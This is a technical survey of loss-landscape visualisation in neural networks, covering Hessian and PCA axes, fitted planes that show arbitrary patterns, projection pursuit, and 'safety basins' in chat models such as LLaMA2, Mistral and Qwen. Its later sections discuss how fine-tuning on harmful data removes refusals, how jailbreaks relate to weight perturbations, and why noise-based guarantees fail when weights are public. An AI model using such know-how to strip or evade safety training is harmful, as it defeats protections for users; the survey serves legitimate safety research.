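Several recent papers have replaced random axes with eigenvectors of the Hessian. *A Geometric Perspective on Stabilizing Value Conflict Resolution* (2026), which studies how language models handle conflicts between values, plots the loss along the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. It argues that random filter-normalized directions often miss the sharpest changes. Language models can also be flat in most directions and steep in the worst ones. These axes are suitable for measuring sharpness but poor for finding a saddle. In both networks that Böttcher and Wheeler studied, the largest curvatures were upward, and Li, Li and Zhan found that a plane through two eigenvectors with upward curvature looks much like a random plane.

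*Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) uses the eigenvectors of the largest and smallest eigenvalues instead of random directions. It studies a model whose layers multiply together, so rescaling neighbouring layers leaves the result unchanged and each minimum belongs to a continuous set of equally good ones. The paper notes that random directions may therefore be uninformative about how training moves.

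Plotting along Hessian eigenvectors doesn't remove the problem of scale, however. In the two-weight example, the largest eigenvalue was 4 at one scale and 200 at the other, even though the function was the same. A plot along its eigenvector would look much sharper in the second case. Böttcher and Wheeler gave their Hessian directions unit length and applied no filter normalization. Their plots can show that a point is a saddle, because rescaling a network in this way doesn't remove a downward direction. But comparing basin widths in two such plots could repeat the mistake that filter normalization was designed to prevent.

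The principal directions also change from place to place. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) examines regions that look flat, and plots the loss along a line of saddle points with a second axis that follows the eigenvector of the smallest eigenvalue. This eigenvector usually rotates along the line, so the paper recalculates it at every point, and the resulting surface is not a slice through a flat plane. In an ordinary plot, an eigenvector calculated at the centre may not be the most important direction near the edge.

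Adding axes helps only up to a point. Two basins that a ridge separates in a plane may connect through a third dimension, so a plot can appear to show a trap that training could easily leave. Chen and colleagues found such false separations in plots of a network that predicts chemical reactions, and used up to five eigenvectors to resolve them. With 11 points per axis, a plane takes 121 loss evaluations, while five dimensions take 161,051. Chen and colleagues consider dense grids impractical beyond five dimensions for large models, which leaves nearly all of the millions of directions unsampled.

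## Planes chosen to fit: arbitrary patterns and curves made by chance

A random plane tends to hide structure because it wasn't chosen to show any. Choosing a plane to fit a pattern, however, can suggest structure that the model doesn't have. A search through enough planes can find one that shows almost any pattern, and a plane fitted to pure noise can show a clean curve.

### Drawing pictures with the loss

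Skorokhodov and Burtsev (2019), in *Loss Landscape Sightseeing with Multi-Point Optimization*, searched for pictures in the loss landscape of a small convolutional image classifier. They shrank a black-and-white image to about 50 by 50 pixels and matched each pixel to a point on a plane in weight space:

$$w_{\alpha,\beta} = w_O + \alpha\, w_{\text{right}} + \beta\, w_{\text{up}}$$

Here $w_O$ is one corner of the picture, the other two vectors are its axes, and α and β count pixels. Each of the 2,500 pixels represents a complete network, and all of the networks lie on one plane. Gradient descent adjusted the three vectors, with the axes kept perpendicular and equally long, until the networks at black pixels had a low loss and those at white pixels had a high loss. A white pixel needed a loss of only 2.5, slightly worse than the 2.3 that a network gets by giving ten classes equal probability.

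Skorokhodov and Burtsev found every pattern of adequate size they tried, on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. For Fashion-MNIST, the picture looked almost the same whether they computed the loss on training or test data. They concluded that loss surfaces can be very curved and badly behaved.

The search also had a lot of freedom. None of the three vectors was fixed in advance, so the program could choose the networks as well as the plane. Going by the paper's description, the network for clothing images has about 153,000 weights, so the program could adjust some 460,000 numbers to meet 2,500 black-or-white requirements.

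In a second experiment, Skorokhodov and Burtsev used random masks of 30 by 30 pixels, and networks with batch normalization fitted them much less well than networks without it. They took this as a sign that batch normalization makes the loss surface smoother. But a failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the pattern may exist on a plane that the optimizer didn't reach. Their method also needed a special adjustment to work properly with batch normalization.

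### Why every pattern exists somewhere

The first theorem in *A Deep Neural Network's Loss Surface Contains Every Low-dimensional Pattern* (Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues, 2019) extends this result to any smooth pattern, any dataset and any sufficiently large network. The proof is easiest to follow for a network with one output, a squared-error loss and a pattern $T(h_1, h_2)$ with values between 0 and 1.

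If all the weights in the first layer are zero, the layer passes on only its biases, whatever the input is. Two of those biases can then serve as the plot's coordinates, $h_1$ and $h_2$, with the others set to zero. Moving across the plot changes only these two parameters of the network.

The remaining layers receive nothing except $h_1$ and $h_2$, so the network's output is some function $q(h_1, h_2)$. By the universal approximation theorem, a large enough network can come as close as desired to any continuous function. It remains to find the function that produces the pattern. If the network gives the same answer p to every example, its average loss is

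$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p-y_i)^2 = (p-\bar{y})^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y)$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the correct answers and Var(y) their variance. Train the remaining layers to output $q = \bar{y} + \sqrt{T(h_1,h_2)}$, and the loss becomes $T(h_1,h_2)$ plus a constant. The loss plot then shows the pattern.

Such patterns are easy to find because fitting q is an ordinary supervised learning problem with the plot's coordinates as inputs. The formula depends on the dataset only through its labels, so the pattern reappears on any test set with the same mix of labels. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that it would even carry over between handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10 photographs, because all three have ten equally common classes. Every network on this plane ignores its input, so the picture doesn't show how well any of them can classify.

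Their second theorem puts a good network inside the pattern. This time only the weights leading to the two coordinate units are zero. The other units in the first layer keep random weights and pass on information about the input, and the proof assumes that they give different inputs different signals. The later layers can then respond to both the coordinates and the input. For squared error, they learn to answer

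$$y_i + \sqrt{T(h_1,h_2)}$$

for example i. Where the pattern has the value 0.04, every answer is 0.2 too high and the loss is 0.04. Where the pattern reaches zero, every answer is right. With a large enough network, the loss at the lowest point of the pattern comes as close as desired to the global minimum. This is nearer to what Skorokhodov and Burtsev did, because training pushed their black pixels towards correct classification. The guarantee that the pattern transfers to test data no longer holds, although Czarnecki and colleagues still expect it to transfer.

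In both constructions, each axis of the plot is a single bias, which might look like an innocent choice. A developer could in principle train an accurate network whose loss forms a smooth bowl along two specified biases, whatever shape the loss has in other directions.

Czarnecki and colleagues also warn about training methods that reward a preferred shape of the loss on a low-dimensional section. They say networks might "cheat" by meeting such a constraint "independently from their operation over input space". Training could produce that shape by adjusting a few weights, without making the intended change to how the network handles images.

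### What redrawing a random plane can achieve

These theorems prove that any given pattern appears on some plane for some setting of the weights, but not that every pattern exists around a particular trained network, let alone that a random plane through that network could show any pattern. Random planes through one network tend to look alike, as nearly all of them did at Böttcher and Wheeler's artificial saddle.

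Somebody could still draw many random planes and publish the most attractive one, but this gives much less freedom than optimization. By the earlier formula for random planes, the best of a million draws in a space of 153,000 dimensions would capture only about 1.4% of a given direction's length. A detailed portrait requires particular directions, so redrawing has practically no chance of producing one.

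Selection matters more when the desired feature is merely uncommon. With Böttcher and Wheeler's saddle, a person who drew 1,000 planes would find about five that show a saddle. They could publish any of those, or publish only planes that show a bowl. A reader can't judge such a plot without knowing how its maker chose the plane.

### How a random walk becomes a parabola

Most people who choose a plane deliberately are only trying to see something. A random plane, for example, is nearly useless for plotting the path that training took. When Chatzimichailidis, Pfreundt and colleagues (2019) plotted a small image classifier's training run on a random plane in *GradVis*, the path barely left its starting point.

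The usual remedy is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. When PCA is applied to weights saved during training, the first two directions form the plane that captures the most variation in the path. The run that Chatzimichailidis and colleagues plotted spirals neatly into a minimum on such a plane.

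Li and colleagues concluded from such an analysis that training paths lie in an extremely low-dimensional space, and suggested that large, nearly convex regions of the loss landscape could explain this. To judge that inference, we need to know what PCA shows when there is no loss landscape. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) gives the answer for a random walk whose steps are independent random draws with a mean of zero.

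Suppose the walk has n steps of typical length 1, in a space with far more than n dimensions. Random steps in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another. By Pythagoras, the positions after s and t steps are therefore separated by

$$\|x_s - x_t\|^2 \approx |s-t|$$

This formula contains almost no randomness. All such walks have practically the same shape and differ only in orientation, which doesn't affect a PCA plot.

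To find the plot, note that $x_s$ and $x_t$ have their first min(s, t) steps in common, so their dot product is about min(s, t). PCA takes the table of these dot products, adjusted so that the mean position is zero, and finds its eigenvectors. Each eigenvector u lists the path's coordinates along one component, up to a scale factor. The inverse of the unadjusted table has 2 along the diagonal and −1 on either side, except in one corner. Away from the two ends of the walk, an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ therefore satisfies

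$$2u_t - u_{t-1} - u_{t+1} = \frac{u_t}{\lambda}$$

The left side measures how strongly the curve bends back towards zero at step t. The bend is proportional to the height, which is the defining property of a sine or cosine wave. Subtracting the mean leaves only waves that are level at both ends:

$$u_k(t) \propto \cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right), \qquad \lambda_k \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

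The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so component k takes the following share of the variance:

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The first component accounts for 61 per cent of the variance, the second for 15 per cent, and the first twelve together for about 95 per cent. A walk of 1,000 steps in 1,000 nearly perpendicular directions looks as if it took place mostly in a plane. An intermediate formula in the paper would give only 20 per cent for the first component, because it divides by the total variance calculated before the mean is subtracted, but the final formula is correct.

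Along the first component, the path follows half a cosine wave, moving once from one side to the other. Along the second, it follows a full wave. Since cos 2φ = 2cos²φ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola that turns halfway through the walk. Other pairs of components give other Lissajous curves, the figures a point traces when its two coordinates oscillate at different frequencies. The parabola's turn here comes entirely from the method, but an overseer who saw it might think that training had reached a critical moment and changed course.

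Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The gap between the predicted and simulated coordinates was generally smaller than the width of the plotted line. The curves were noisier but still recognizable with only 1,000 dimensions and noise that was stronger in some directions than in others.

They then added a pull towards a minimum, which at each step removes a fraction α of the distance to it. In two dimensions, such a walk keeps returning to the minimum. In very high dimensions it practically never does, and instead wanders over a sphere around the minimum with radius

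$$r_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha(2-\alpha)}}$$

For α = 0.001, the radius is about 22 step lengths, and a walk that starts at the minimum behaves like a free random walk for roughly the first 500 steps. If the pull varies by direction, the directions where it is weakest come to dominate the PCA plot. A plane fitted to a noisy path can therefore favour directions in which the loss hardly changes.

### Paths of real networks

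Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared these walks with two image classifiers. One was a linear model trained on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps. The other was ResNet-50-v2, a network with about 25 million weights, trained on ImageNet for 150,000 steps. PCA on 25 million dimensions was impractical, so they first projected the ResNet's weights onto a random 30,000-dimensional subspace.

In the middle of training, ResNet-50-v2's path looked almost identical to a random walk. The main differences were that the first component took an even larger share of the variance and the ends of the parabola turned slightly outwards. Both differences suggest a steady drift in one direction on top of the random movement. The resemblance weakened later in training. The linear model moved in a more consistent direction at first and later behaved more like a walk held near a minimum.

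The parabola in the plot of ResNet-50-v2's training is not evidence that training is low-dimensional or that it made a turn, because a random walk with no loss landscape produces the same curve. Training itself is not a random walk, since the network reached 71.5 per cent accuracy on validation images, which random steps would never achieve. Li and colleagues' convex regions may exist, but the concentration of variance in a few components is poor evidence for them.

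PCA showed the drift in ResNet-50-v2 as a departure from the curve of a pure random walk, so Chatzimichailidis and colleagues go too far when they call PCA useless for plotting training paths. They argue that it always gives the same trajectory, and prefer to plot the path along the two Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

A PCA plot can also be useful when other measurements support it. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applies PCA to the changing outputs of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, as they learn regression tasks. The plotted paths have turning points, which the paper says can be Lissajous artefacts. It treats them as meaningful only because they agree with a separate measurement, the loss on a wider range of tasks than the network trained on. In a network trained on 512 tasks,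 that loss was lowest at step 34,400 of 150,000.

Such curves can also come from data that isn't a random walk. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss Shinn's finding that PCA produces oscillations from signals that merely vary smoothly over time or space, as many recordings of brain activity do. Saved weights also change gradually, so neighbouring points on a training path are similar even when the movement isn't random. Dyer and Kording also show three data sets with identical principal components: a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several Gaussians, and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

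*High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017) describes a way to check a flat map against distances in the original data. In a high-dimensional random walk, the squared distance between two positions grows in proportion to the number of steps between them. The paper applied this test to the evolution of H3N2 influenza, which researchers had mapped in two dimensions. The measurements were consistent with a high-dimensional random walk, and a low-dimensional one was very unlikely to have produced them.

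### Typical and selected views of a point cloud

Statisticians met both sides of this problem earlier, in clouds of data points. Diaconis and Freedman (1984) proved in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* that, under suitable conditions, most projections of high-dimensional data look approximately like a featureless bell curve, or Gaussian. Roughly, the points must be nearly equal in length and nearly perpendicular to one another. This happens because a random direction's components along perpendicular axes behave almost like independent draws from a bell curve. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives versions of the result for a fixed number of points and dimensions.

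*On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011) explains that if the lengths vary, most projections look like a mixture of bell curves with the same centre. Gilmer and colleagues used two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The bell curves for these spheres have standard deviations of 0.045 and 0.058. The curves overlap almost completely, although every point of one sphere is at least 0.3 from the other.

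The gap between clusters can disappear in the same way. Suppose two round clusters in 4,096 dimensions have centres 20 standard deviations apart. They don't overlap in the full space, but on a random plane their centres are typically only 0.44 standard deviations apart, so the clusters merge into one blob.

Projection pursuit is a statistical method of searching for projections that don't look Gaussian, in the hope that they reveal structure. Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, showed that the projections such a search can find in pure Gaussian noise depend on the ratio of dimensions to data points.

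| Dimensions per data point as the data grow | Projections available in pure noise |
|---|---|
| Tends to zero | All look Gaussian |
| Approaches a fixed positive number | Some non-Gaussian shapes, but not every shape |
| Grows without limit | Any distribution |

The result for unlimited growth is compatible with Diaconis and Freedman's because theirs describes most projections, while this one shows that an unusual projection exists. *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) makes the same distinction for a similar pair of results. A search can find the unusual projection even though a random draw almost never will.

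Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, proved an exact version for finite data. If n points in general position have at least n − 1 variables, some projection shows them in any two-dimensional arrangement, up to stretching and slanting. To see why, let $x_i$ be the data points and $y_i$ the horizontal positions we want, and look for a direction w and a constant c such that

$$w \cdot x_i + c = y_i$$

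for every i. This gives n linear equations, and with n − 1 variables there are n unknowns, so a solution exists. The vertical positions work the same way.

Pires and Branco used this theorem to find a projection of 400 face photographs, each with 10,304 pixels, that showed a pattern they had chosen. They also projected 62 tissue samples, measured on 2,000 genes, so that the tumour and normal samples formed two separate groups. By the same theorem, a suitable plane could arrange the activations of up to 4,097 texts at a layer of Solar Open in any pattern, or the 1,500 saved points of a training path along any curve.

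Projections can mislead even when there are more points than dimensions. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) cites a classical result about Gaussian noise in N dimensions: as long as the number of points stays clearly below 2N, there is almost certainly a direction in which they all project to the positive side of zero. This implies that in 4,096 dimensions, some direction will almost certainly separate nearly 8,000 random points into two groups assigned by coin toss.

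Even when the direction exists, a computer may not be able to find it. Huang and colleagues study noise in which the numbers of points and dimensions grow in proportion. They determine exactly which one-dimensional shapes a large class of algorithms, including many gradient-based ones, can find in it. In their view, a projection suggests real structure only if its shape lies outside this set. Zhou and Montanari had earlier proved limits on how far any one-dimensional projection of such noise can be from a bell curve, in *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit* (2022).

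Restricting the search also helps. Bickel and colleagues showed that if each projection may use only a few variables, all such projections of the noise look Gaussian in the limit. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) studies the benefit of searching a smaller subspace when one already knows the other directions carry no relevant information.

When no theorem applies, an analyst can run the same analysis on artificial data that lacks the suspected structure. Pires and Branco did this for five methods of detecting outliers in the tissue samples. They generated 500 Gaussian data sets with the same size, means and covariances as the real one. Each method had a nominal error rate of 2.5 per cent, so it should have flagged about one of the 40 tumour samples by chance.

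| Method | Outliers flagged in the real tumour samples | Median flagged in artificial data |
|---|---|---|
| ROBPCA | 10 | 12 |
| PCOUT | 6 | 4 |
| SIGN1 | 21 | 17 |
| SIGN2 | 8 | 2 |
| SH | 5 | 2 |

ROBPCA flagged fewer samples in the real data than it typically did in the artificial data, so its ten outliers are not evidence of anything unusual. SIGN2 flagged four times as many, so some of its outliers may be real. When Pires and Branco repeated the simulation with five genes instead of 2,000, the counts were closer to the expected number for every method except PCOUT.

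## Safety basins in language models: flat in most directions, steep in the worst

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, a process called safety alignment. Users often adapt these models by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can weaken the refusals, sometimes even when the new examples are harmless. An overseer would like to know in advance how far the weights can move before the model stops refusing harmful requests. Several papers address this question by plotting a safety score, instead of the loss, over slices through weight space.

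### A flat floor with steep sides

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) plotted such slices for four chat models with seven or eight billion weights each: LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna. They rescaled each random direction layer by layer, a coarser form of filter normalization, so that a step of α changes every layer by α times the length of that layer's weight vector. At 20 steps along each axis, they gave the perturbed model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and measured the attack success rate, the share of requests that the model didn't refuse. A program recognized refusals by their stock phrases.

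Close to the original weights, the attack success rate stayed about as low as in the original model. Farther out, it rose almost like a step function. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a safety basin. They found one in all four models, and the shape persisted with a second set of requests and with a language model as the judge. The 13-billion-weight LLaMA2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion version.

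The phrase-matching program counts gibberish as a successful attack, so some points outside the basin aren't dangerous. In one set of sample answers from LLaMA2, the model complied fluently with a harmful request at α = −0.25, refused it at +0.25, and produced nonsense at −0.5 and +0.5. The edge of the basin does reflect a loss of safety, but in the outermost parts of the plot the model can no longer write coherently.

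The model can also change within the flat floor. At α = 0.25, LLaMA2 still refused the harmful request but failed a simple sum that the original model had got right. The scoring also hides gradual changes. Peng and colleagues made the model's answers deterministic, so a refusal that becomes less likely still counts as a refusal until another answer becomes more likely.

### VISAGE as a measure of fine-tuning risk

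Peng and colleagues turn the plot into a score, VISAGE, which they propose as a measure of how risky a model is to fine-tune. For a single random direction it is

$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim U(-0.5,\,0.5)}\left[S_{\max}-S(\alpha)\right], \qquad S(\alpha) < S_{\max}$$

Here S is the attack success rate and $S_{\max}$ is 100, so a higher score means a safer neighbourhood. They average the score over three random directions, because adding more, up to eight, hardly changed the result. Such stability is expected in billions of dimensions, where random directions tend to look alike, but it reveals little about directions that aren't random.

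The condition on the right of the formula excludes points where the attack success rate is 100. If the rate is 0 inside a basin and 100 everywhere outside, VISAGE is therefore 100 however narrow the basin is. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest measuring width separately in future work. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), however, describes VISAGE as a measure of the basin's volume, with a higher score indicating a larger basin.

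LLaMA3 scored highest, at 90.4 with LLaMA2's system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), followed by LLaMA2 at 85.3, Mistral at 82.0 and Vicuna at 77.4. To test whether the score predicts fine-tuning risk, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on three harmful datasets of increasing size. The attack success rates below are for 520 requests.

| | LLaMA2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
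| VISAGE | 85.32 | 73.26 |
| Attack success before fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| After the smallest harmful dataset | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| After the middle one | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| After the largest | 95.4% | 96.7% |

This is weak support for VISAGE. The model with the higher score remained slightly safer, but both had lost nearly all their refusals. A random guess would also order two models correctly half the time, and the attack success rates before fine-tuning already gave the same order. If we treat the 520 requests as independent, the gaps between the models are about one to two standard errors.

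The VISAGE score is also unstable. Vicuna scores 73.26 in this comparison and 77.37 in another table of the same paper, a difference about as large as the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking. An earlier version of Mistral, with the same weights throughout, scored from 20.8 to 86.2 depending on its system prompt, so the score describes a model and its system prompt together.

Later papers have adopted these ideas. *AsFT* (2025) formally defines the safety basin as the set of points (α, β), within fixed limits, at which the safety score stays below a threshold. It draws the two directions at random, so this basin is a region of one random plane, not of the full weight space. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) plots the loss instead of a safety score and uses gradients to help choose its two directions. It compares LLaMA-3 8B before and after fine-tuning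 with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. The loss surface changed by about 13 per cent for harmful content and about 72 per cent for general data. The paper takes this as evidence that safety-relevant regions keep their structure during fine-tuning, but the comparison covers only the plotted plane.

### Most directions and the worst one

In *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared random directions with deliberately harmful ones. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen et al., 2026). They tested the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B on general knowledge (the MMLU benchmark), school mathematics (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval) and safety (AdvBench). Each plot shows a test score along a line through the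 trained weights, rescaled so that 0 is the best value on the plot and 1 the worst. The random and harmful cases differ only in the line's direction, δ.

Chen, Dong and colleagues plot what they call the most-case landscape by drawing each entry of δ independently from a bell curve with variance 1. Different draws gave nearly identical plots. All four abilities formed basins, and the general knowledge basin was the widest. The safety basin was about as wide as that one in Llama and Qwen but much narrower in Mistral. They infer that Mistral may lose its safety training more easily when users fine-tune it. But they add noise of the same variance to every weight, without the per-layer rescaling that Peng and colleagues use, so differences between model families may partly reflect the scale of the weights.

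Peng and colleagues had found a basin only for safety, and a gradual decline for knowledge questions. Chen, Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to scoring. The earlier knowledge tests scored the probabilities the model gave to possible answers, which change smoothly, while Chen, Dong and colleagues scored the answers it generated. If they are right, the steep sides of the safety basin come at least partly from how people score refusals.

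For the worst-case landscape, an optimizer searches for the most damaging δ of the same length as a random δ. In all three models, all four curves overlap completely and have already reached the maximum loss at the smallest step plotted. The loss therefore rises sharply within the first step, but the plots don't show exactly where. An optimizer may also miss the true worst direction, which could be even steeper.

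The optimized direction destroys general knowledge along with safety, so a model at the foot of the cliff is useless rather than selectively dangerous. Directions taken from actual fine-tuning are more relevant to an overseer. Chen, Dong and colleagues plotted three of them for Qwen2.5-7B, again at the same length as a random δ:

| Direction | Shape of the landscape |
|---|---|
| Towards the developer's own further-tuned version | A basin much like the random one |
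| Towards a version fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset | A narrower, sharper basin |
| Towards a version fine-tuned on harmful data | Rapid loss of all abilities |

### What 44 clean directions establish

The same model has both the basin and the cliff. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen, Dong and colleagues report with 99 per cent confidence that the average safety score, where 1 is now the best value, is at least 0.9 under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. Every direction might score exactly 0.9, so this average doesn't imply that 90 per cent of directions are fully safe.

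A claim about the share of clean directions needs few samples, however many weights the model has. If at most 90 per cent of directions were clean, the chance that n independent random directions were all clean would be at most $0.9^n$. For n = 44 this is 0.0097, just under 1 per cent. Anyone who tests 44 random directions and finds no failure can therefore say with 99 per cent confidence that more than 90 per cent of directions are clean. A two-sided confidence interval, which splits the permitted error between both ends, needs 51.

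More samples lower the bound but never bring it to zero. After n clean draws, harmful directions could still make up about 4.6/n of the total at the same confidence, so ruling out a share q takes roughly 4.6/q draws. That share can be extremely small. Suppose one direction in a space of seven billion dimensions is harmful, and count as close to it any direction that has at least 1 per cent of its length along it. Even by this loose standard, the usual bound for high-dimensional spheres implies that a random direction is close less than once in $10^{152{,}000}$ draws. A single exact direction has a share of zero, so no finite number of random draws can exclude it.

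A simple model shows how a wide basin and a nearby cliff can coexist. Suppose a language model stops refusing once its weights have moved more than 0.015 along one particular direction u, and no other movement matters. Add noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.003 to each of seven billion weights. The total length of the perturbation is almost exactly

$$\sigma\sqrt{d} = 0.003 \times \sqrt{7\times 10^9} \approx 251$$

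but its component along u is typically only 0.003. Crossing the cliff takes a component five times as large as that, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws. Practically every random slice would show a flat floor out to a distance of 251, with the cliff 0.015 away. The gap between the two distances grows with √d, like the gap between random noise and adversarial attacks in input space.

### Why fine-tuning is not a random step

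Fine-tuning computes its direction from the training data. For small steps, moving along the gradient of a loss changes that loss about √d times as much as a typical random step of the same length, where d is the number of weights. For a model with seven billion weights, that is about 84,000 times as much. If the training examples show a model complying with harmful requests, the direction that fits them fastest is likely to weaken refusals quickly too. Harmless examples aren't chosen to weaken refusals, but their gradient can still have a component along a harmful direction, and even a tiny component is far larger than a random direction would typically have. *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* concludes that adversarial fine-tuning moves along nearly worst-case directions.

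The distances that different changes cover support this account. Chen, Dong and colleagues list how far several related models lie from the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Model | Distance from the chat model |
|---|---|
| The developer's further-tuned version | 152 |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 101 |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca, lower learning rate | 38 |
| Fine-tuned on harmful data | 27 |
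| The base model, before chat training | 26 |

They place all of these within the basin because the distances are less than 251, but 251 is the radius in random directions. The developer's own version moved farthest of the five, yet the landscape towards it looked like the random basin. The harmful version was much closer, but every ability soon collapsed in its direction. The base model is the clearest case, because it is among the nearest points in the table, yet Chen, Dong and colleagues leave base models out of their tests because such models can't hold a conversation at all.

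Peng and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to show how fine-tuning takes a model out of its basin. They note that random directions are nearly perpendicular to the training path and fail to capture it, so they used a plane through the original model and two fine-tuned ones. On this plane, training on harmful data alone takes the model out of the basin, while adding an equal number of safe examples keeps it inside. The plot is informative, but it requires fine-tuning the models first. VISAGE is meant to give a warning before fine-tuning, but it uses the random directions that miss the path.

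*LoX* (2025) chose its axes in a similar way. It plots the attack success rate of a LLaMA-2-7B model, aligned with 65,600 examples, along a direction associated with safety training and an average of fine-tuning directions. On this plane the aligned model sits in a "narrow valley", and even fine-tuning on harmless data can push it out. The paper's method moves the weights farther along the safety direction, into a flatter zone where the same fine-tuning no longer reaches the edge. The plot is good evidence about the two kinds of fine-tuning shown, but another dataset could push the weights in a direction outside the plane.

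### A guarantee for a model with added noise

Random directions can support a guarantee about the worst direction if the developer changes the model. Instead of using the weights θ as they are, the developer adds fresh random noise to them before each use. The score of this smoothed model is an average over noisy copies. The best reply to the objection about rare directions is a theorem about such averages, which Chen, Dong and colleagues take from earlier work on noisy inputs and apply to weights. Let p be the smoothed model's average score before fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1, and p′ its average score afterwards. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance r in any direction whatever, then

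$$p' \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve.

A weaker version of the bound shows why noise helps. A small change to the weights shifts the cloud of noisy copies, but most of the shifted cloud overlaps with the old one, so the average can change only through the copies that the shift adds or removes. The average changes fastest when every copy on one side of the cloud scores 1 and every copy on the other side scores 0. Its rate of change is then $1/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$ per unit of distance, and it can't exceed this however sharply the original model's score changes.

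The theorem makes no assumption about the shape of the landscape, but it requires a bounded score and noise in all the weights, before and after fine-tuning. Its guarantee applies only to the score on the requests used in the test. Without further assumptions, nobody can improve the formula. In the example with the flat cliff, a smoothed model that moves straight towards the cliff loses exactly as much as the formula allows.

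The guaranteed distances are nevertheless tiny. The table gives the distance at which the guaranteed score falls to one half for σ = 0.003, and the number of noisy copies that would all have to pass to establish p with 99 per cent confidence. It assumes that each copy either passes or fails.

| Average score p | Clean copies needed | Guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 0.0038 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 0.0070 |
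| 0.999 | 4,603 | 0.0093 |
| 0.99999 | 460,515 | 0.0128 |

With p = 0.9, the guarantee reaches about one 65,000th of the way to the basin's edge in random directions. Using ten thousand times as many clean copies extends it by a factor of only 3.3. Chen, Dong and colleagues give a guaranteed distance of 0.1, which is larger than the formula allows with these values. Even so, every fine-tuning run they list, including the harmful one, went beyond it. They acknowledge that the bound is loose, and point out that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't follow the worst direction and can usually go much farther without harm. That is reasonable to expect from the fine-tuning runs observed, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

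The guarantee also depends on who runs the model. A company that fine-tunes and serves a model itself can keep adding the noise, but if the weights are public, somebody else can run the model without it, and the theorem no longer applies.

Averaging over many noisy copies takes a lot of compute, so Chen, Dong and colleagues suggest running just one. Their bound for a single copy includes an extra term that depends on how fast the original, unsmoothed score can change with the weights. The steep drop in the worst directions suggests that this rate is very large, and it has no finite limit for a score that jumps between pass and fail, so the single-copy bound guarantees little.

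They also extend the theorem to jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get past a model's refusals. Replacing one token with another has the same effect as changing the weights that turn tokens into lists of numbers, so a guarantee for weights also applies to inputs. For Qwen2.5-7B, the guarantee covers little more than swaps between rarely used special tokens, or between a word with and without a space in front. Adding noise to the weights may protect against more jailbreaks in practice than the theorem can prove. Peng and colleagues found that small random changes to the weights of LLaMA2 and Vicuna made known jailbreaks much less successful, though only six of the jailbreak prompts were aimed at LLaMA2. They warn that attackers could design jailbreaks that work on many perturbed copies at once.

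A wider basin would extend the guarantee in proportion. Chen, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model of half a billion weights with noise added at every training step, and report that this can easily make basins five times as large. The model could then hold a basic conversation under noise that made the original produce incoherent text. But it performed about as well as a model trained on the fine-tuning data alone, as if its pre-training had been lost. They suspect that adding the noise during pre-training would avoid this, but they lacked the computing resources to test it. A fivefold gain would bring the largest distance in the table to only 0.064, while the gentler of the two Alpaca runs moved the weights by 38.

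## Embedding plots that exaggerate clusters and hide outliers

Slices suit functions such as the loss or a safety score, but people often view a network's activations in embedding plots made with t-SNE or UMAP. Each dot represents one item, such as a text or image, and readers look for clusters, gaps and outliers. Much of the evidence about these plots comes from biology, where researchers use them to sort single cells by the activity of thousands of genes.

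### How t-SNE and UMAP place the points

In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced the older method. It starts by turning distances between data points into probabilities. For each point i, it gives every other point j a weight $w_{ij}$ that falls with the distance $d_{ij}$ between them, then divides by the sum of the weights:

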